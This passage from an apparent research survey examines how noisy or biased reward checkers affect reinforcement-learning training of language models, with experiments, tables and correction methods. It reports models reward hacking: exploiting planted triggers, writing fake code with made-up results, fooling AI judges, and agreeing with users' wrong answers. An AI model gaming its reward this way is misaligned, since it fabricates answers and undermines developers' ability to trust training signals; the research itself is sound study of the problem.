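Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what happens when the checker makes mistakes at random. The average advantage of a good answer exceeds that of a bad one by $J/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If $p$ is the share of bad answers and $\eta$ sets the speed of learning, then

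$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2.$$

Bad answers gradually disappear if $J$ is positive and take over if $J$ is negative. If $J$ is zero, there is no systematic change. A noisy checker with a positive $J$ therefore slows learning but, in theory, doesn't change the final result. The formula also implies that a model that never produces a good answer can't learn to produce one, because training only makes existing behaviour more or less common.

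In Gupta and Joshi's experiments on Python programming, learning reversed when $J$ fell below zero. Developers can't train forever, so noise matters even when $J$ is positive. The model scored 20.8 without noise, but with $J$ at 0.3 it scored 16.0 when most of the errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives.

Some models can learn despite a lot of random error in their rewards. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 7B on mathematics problems, but rewarded wrong answers instead of right ones on a random 40% of the problems. The model's accuracy on MATH-500, a standard test, still rose from 5% to a peak of 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without noise. Reversing 40% of the rewards leaves $J$ at 0.2. Training failed at 50%, where $J$ is zero, as the theory predicts.

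The result also held in a test on open-ended questions. Training against a 75% accurate reward model worked almost as well as training against an 85% accurate one, but training against a 65% accurate one worked much worse.

Lv and colleagues' mathematics result may partly reflect what the model had already learned. They also rewarded phrases such as "first I need to" without checking the answers. Accuracy peaked at 70.2%, then declined because the model kept revisiting its reasoning until it ran out of space to answer. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards raised a related Qwen model's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. That model could also complete over half of the test's problems from their opening words, so it had probably already seen many of them.

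Random errors did more harm in other experiments. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed in Lv and colleagues' experiments when they reversed 30% of the rewards, although $J$ was still 0.4. In another study in the survey, reversing up to 15% of rewards for whole groups of answers lowered performance by less than 2 points, but reversing 10% answer by answer lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. Lv and colleagues had expected errors on individual answers to do less harm than errors on whole groups.

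*Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) reports the largest losses. Random errors lowered performance by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model. The study limited how far the model could move from its starting point and left out a common safeguard against large training steps. Restoring the safeguard in a short test recovered about 6 points, so the training method seems to explain part of the loss.

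### Planting predictable errors in a checker

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested predictable errors directly. They trained two small models, Qwen3 1.7B and OLMo3 7B, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program could mark the answers perfectly, so the researchers could add one type of error to its marking and still measure the model's true accuracy. Each training run lasted up to 500 steps, and the model wrote four answers to every problem.

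They distinguish four outcomes. In ideal training, the checker makes almost no errors. In delayed training, the model learns more slowly but reaches a similar accuracy. In a plateau, accuracy rises but levels off below that point. In a collapse, accuracy falls, sometimes to almost zero. The table shows accuracy on 500 new problems after training.

| Error in the checker | Qwen3 1.7B | OLMo3 7B | Outcome |
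|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | Ideal |
| Passes a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delayed |
| Fails a random half of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% | Delayed |
| Fails right answers in one common format | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delayed |
| Passes answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Passes any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
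| Passes any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

The two keywords had different effects because they affected the rest of the answer differently. Models rewarded for "Certainly" put the word at the start and then mostly did the sum properly. Soon nearly every answer passed, so no answer had an advantage over the others and learning stopped. Models rewarded for "python" began writing what looked like Python code, which they couldn't run, and made up the result.

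To predict which errors cause a collapse, Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's conditional advantage as the average advantage, under perfect marking, of the answers that contain it:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{i \in S_t} A_i^*.$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of answers containing trigger $t$, and $A_i^*$ is the advantage an answer would have if the checker made no mistakes. A negative conditional advantage means the trigger tends to appear in worse answers. They then trained separate models on about 60 three-word triggers. Triggers that were common at the start and had a negative conditional advantage caused collapse. Those with a positive one usually caused a plateau.

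How often the trigger appeared before training mattered as much. "Reason step by" and "let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage (−0.13 and −0.14), but "reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of the untrained model's answers and "let me verify" in only 5.9%. Training with "reason step by" as the trigger ended with 2% accuracy. With "let me verify", it ended with 89% because the model stopped using the phrase. A model trained to follow instructions never wrote "python", so the judge's error on that word did it no harm.

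An error rate measured before training is therefore a poor guide to the outcome of training. One experiment compared a checker that accepted near misses on either side of the correct answer with one that accepted them on only one side. The one-sided checker made fewer errors at the start but led to worse results, particularly for OLMo, apparently because it taught the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

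Making the "python" error less predictable removed most of its effect. When the checker passed answers containing the word only 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the model didn't exploit the error, and training was close to ideal. A right answer still passed every time, so once the model could do the sums, the trigger was probably no longer the better way to earn a reward. The experiment doesn't isolate predictability, though, because a trigger that works half as often also rewards fewer wrong answers.

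Predictable false negatives were much less harmful than predictable false positives. In an extreme test, the checker failed every answer written in English. Qwen learned to reply in Chinese, OLMo learned to add repetitive words that confused the language detector, and both then learned to do the sums. Undeserved passes remove a model's reason to improve, whereas it can work around a judge that is too strict about format. It can't learn a subject, though, if the judge fails every answer on it.

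Egashira and colleagues repeated the main experiment with different random seeds, two other training methods and a 32-billion-parameter model, and found the same pattern. All of these runs used a single arithmetic task and errors the researchers had planted, so they show what predictable errors can do, but not how common harmful ones are in real judges.

### Errors in real judges and tests

The 58 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey, which covers work up to September 2026, suggest that this pattern holds more widely. Random errors mostly slow learning, while false positives that the model can learn to trigger cause plateaus or collapse. In one study that used an AI judge, 94% of the trained model's outputs were the same short opening phrase. In another study, 5 of 10 training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge passed. People can also deliberately write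 outputs that fool AI judges.

Models don't find every error, however. When researchers planted eight biases in judges that scored answers against written criteria, the models learned to exploit six of them, taking 68 to 478 training steps. They took longer to find biases that were less related to the task.

Some predictable errors do little harm because the model can't turn them into extra reward. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), Gupta and Joshi trained models on programming problems whose tests missed some bugs. They report that the faulty tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on separate problems by only 0.2. Over 800 steps, the share of undeserved passes held steady in two of the three model families and fell slightly in the third.

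Despite those averages, close to half of the extra reward went to programs with real bugs. These were concentrated in tasks that the researchers could identify beforehand by examining the tests. Repairing the 18 worst sets of tests would remove about half of the undeserved passes. A model trained on the unrepaired tests might not become worse overall, but a developer would overestimate how much it had improved.

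Wrong answer keys do more damage. The investment firm Bridgewater (2026) reports that training on truly wrong answers reduced test accuracy by more than 9%. It explains that models in earlier work learned nearly as well from answers described as "100% incorrect" because many of those answers were correct. The truly wrong answers came from the model's own mistakes, so they were plausible and specific to each question. Gupta and Joshi report that the average loss on five mathematics tests rose steadily, from 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong to 9.8 when all of them were. The model could neither exploit these errors nor average them out.

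A judge's overall accuracy only roughly predicts how useful it will be in training. In one set of experiments, judges with up to 81% accuracy made models worse than before training, and judges with at least 92% made them better. Elsewhere, a checker far more accurate than a standard one improved the trained model by only 0.8 points. The evidence also comes from a narrow range of models, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

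### Correcting the reward during training

If a judge's errors are predictable, a developer could try to correct the reward before the model learns from it. The simplest method applies the Rogan–Gladen formula to each verdict. With $r$ equal to 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the corrected reward is

$$\hat r = \frac{r - (1 - Sp)}{J}.$$

For a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, a pass becomes a reward of 1.17 and a fail becomes −0.5. A good answer then averages 0.9 × 1.17 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 1, and a bad one averages 0.3 × 1.17 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0, the same as under a perfect judge.

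*Noise-corrected GRPO* uses this idea. GRPO's division by the standard deviation would cancel the correction, so the method applies the correction after dividing. The expected training step is then exactly right for a version of GRPO without the division, and approximately right for GRPO itself. The developer has to know both error rates, and the corrected rewards become noisier as $J$ shrinks. In tests with real reward models, the researchers estimated the error rates from a labelled calibration set, and the correction improved mathematics scores by up to 6.7 points.

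A related method in Gupta and Joshi's survey needs only the false-negative rate, which it estimates during training by sending about 10% of the rejected answers to a second checker. When a checker rejected correct answers in certain formats, the method raised the model's score from 20.4 to 31.2. With ordinary checkers, the gain was 1.2 to 2.8 points.

Neither correction has been tested on false positives that a model can learn to trigger, and both would probably fail. They reward all passing answers equally, so a wrong answer that passes because it contains "python" gets the same reward as a right one. The error rates also change as more answers contain the trigger. When the answer keys were wrong but plausible, the method that uses the false-negative rate failed even with the true error rates.

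Another approach builds the errors into the model that learns from people's choices. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring answer $y$ to answer $y'$ is

$$\text{logistic}\big(r(y) - r(y')\big),$$

where $r$ is the quality that the model is trying to learn. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* adjusts this for how well a rater's choice is likely to match the rater's true preferences. A choice between two medical answers by someone with no medical knowledge, for example, could count for less. The developer therefore needs an estimate of each rater's reliability on each kind of question. In a test where raters were likely to be unreliable, the resulting preference model gave more weight to factual accuracy than existing methods did.

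Giving unreliable choices less weight doesn't remove a bias that all the raters share. A shared preference for longer answers, for example, needs a length correction like AlpacaEval's, and developers can make such corrections only for biases they know about.

Evaluation-conditioned training instead tells the model about the judge's flaws. Harris and colleagues add a description of the judge to each training example and, after training, give the model a description of a better judge. They hope the model will learn to connect its behaviour with the description, so that describing an ideal judge produces good behaviour even though no such judge was used in training.

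Two small experiments tested this. In the first, Llama 3.1 8B was trained on politically slanted articles, each with a label such as "strong progressive" or "moderate conservative". When then asked for unbiased writing, the model was even-handed 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% after training without labels and 49.4% with shuffled labels. Before this training, it was even-handed 82.0% of the time, though it refused more requests. The labels therefore prevented less than half of the drop caused by the slanted articles. The AI judge that scored the writing was related to the model that wrote the training articles, which may have affected the results.

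In the second experiment, Qwen 2.5 7B had to say whether a user's answer to a simple sum was right, and the reward often favoured agreeing with wrong answers. Each training prompt stated how easily the evaluator could be swayed. After training, when the researchers described a strict evaluator, the model agreed with 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% after training without the descriptions. Its accuracy rose from 51.5% to 73.8%. But the method worked in only six of nine runs, and in the other three the model kept agreeing with the user.

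This method uses predictability more directly than the others, because the developer has to describe each error correctly. Shuffled labels brought no benefit in either experiment. The method would therefore suit a judge like Judge A, whose errors a developer can describe, better than one like Judge B. Neither experiment tested an error that the developer didn't know about.

Gupta and Joshi found no method shown to work against random errors, fixed errors and errors the model can trigger. Only seven studies had tested a defence against triggerable false positives during training. In one of them, retraining a judge on its known weaknesses prevented all eight collapses seen with the original judge, but the retrained judge had new weaknesses.

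A developer can also mix in some perfectly accurate rewards. When Egashira and colleagues used a perfect checker on one step in ten, most runs that would have plateaued were only delayed. Preventing the "python" collapse required using it on every second step. In most cases the model kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct answers. For tasks that only people can judge reliably, checking one step in ten could take thousands of human labels.

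Noticing the problem takes far fewer labels. In the plateau cases, the flawed checker was passing almost everything by the end of training, although 31% to 46% of the answers were wrong. A person who checked 20 random passes at that point would almost certainly have found a mistake. The answers have to come from the current model, because the false-positive rate can start low and reach nearly 100% within 50 steps. Judges also tend to miss more mistakes as the models they judge become stronger, so a developer should repeat the check even if the model hasn't found a trigger.
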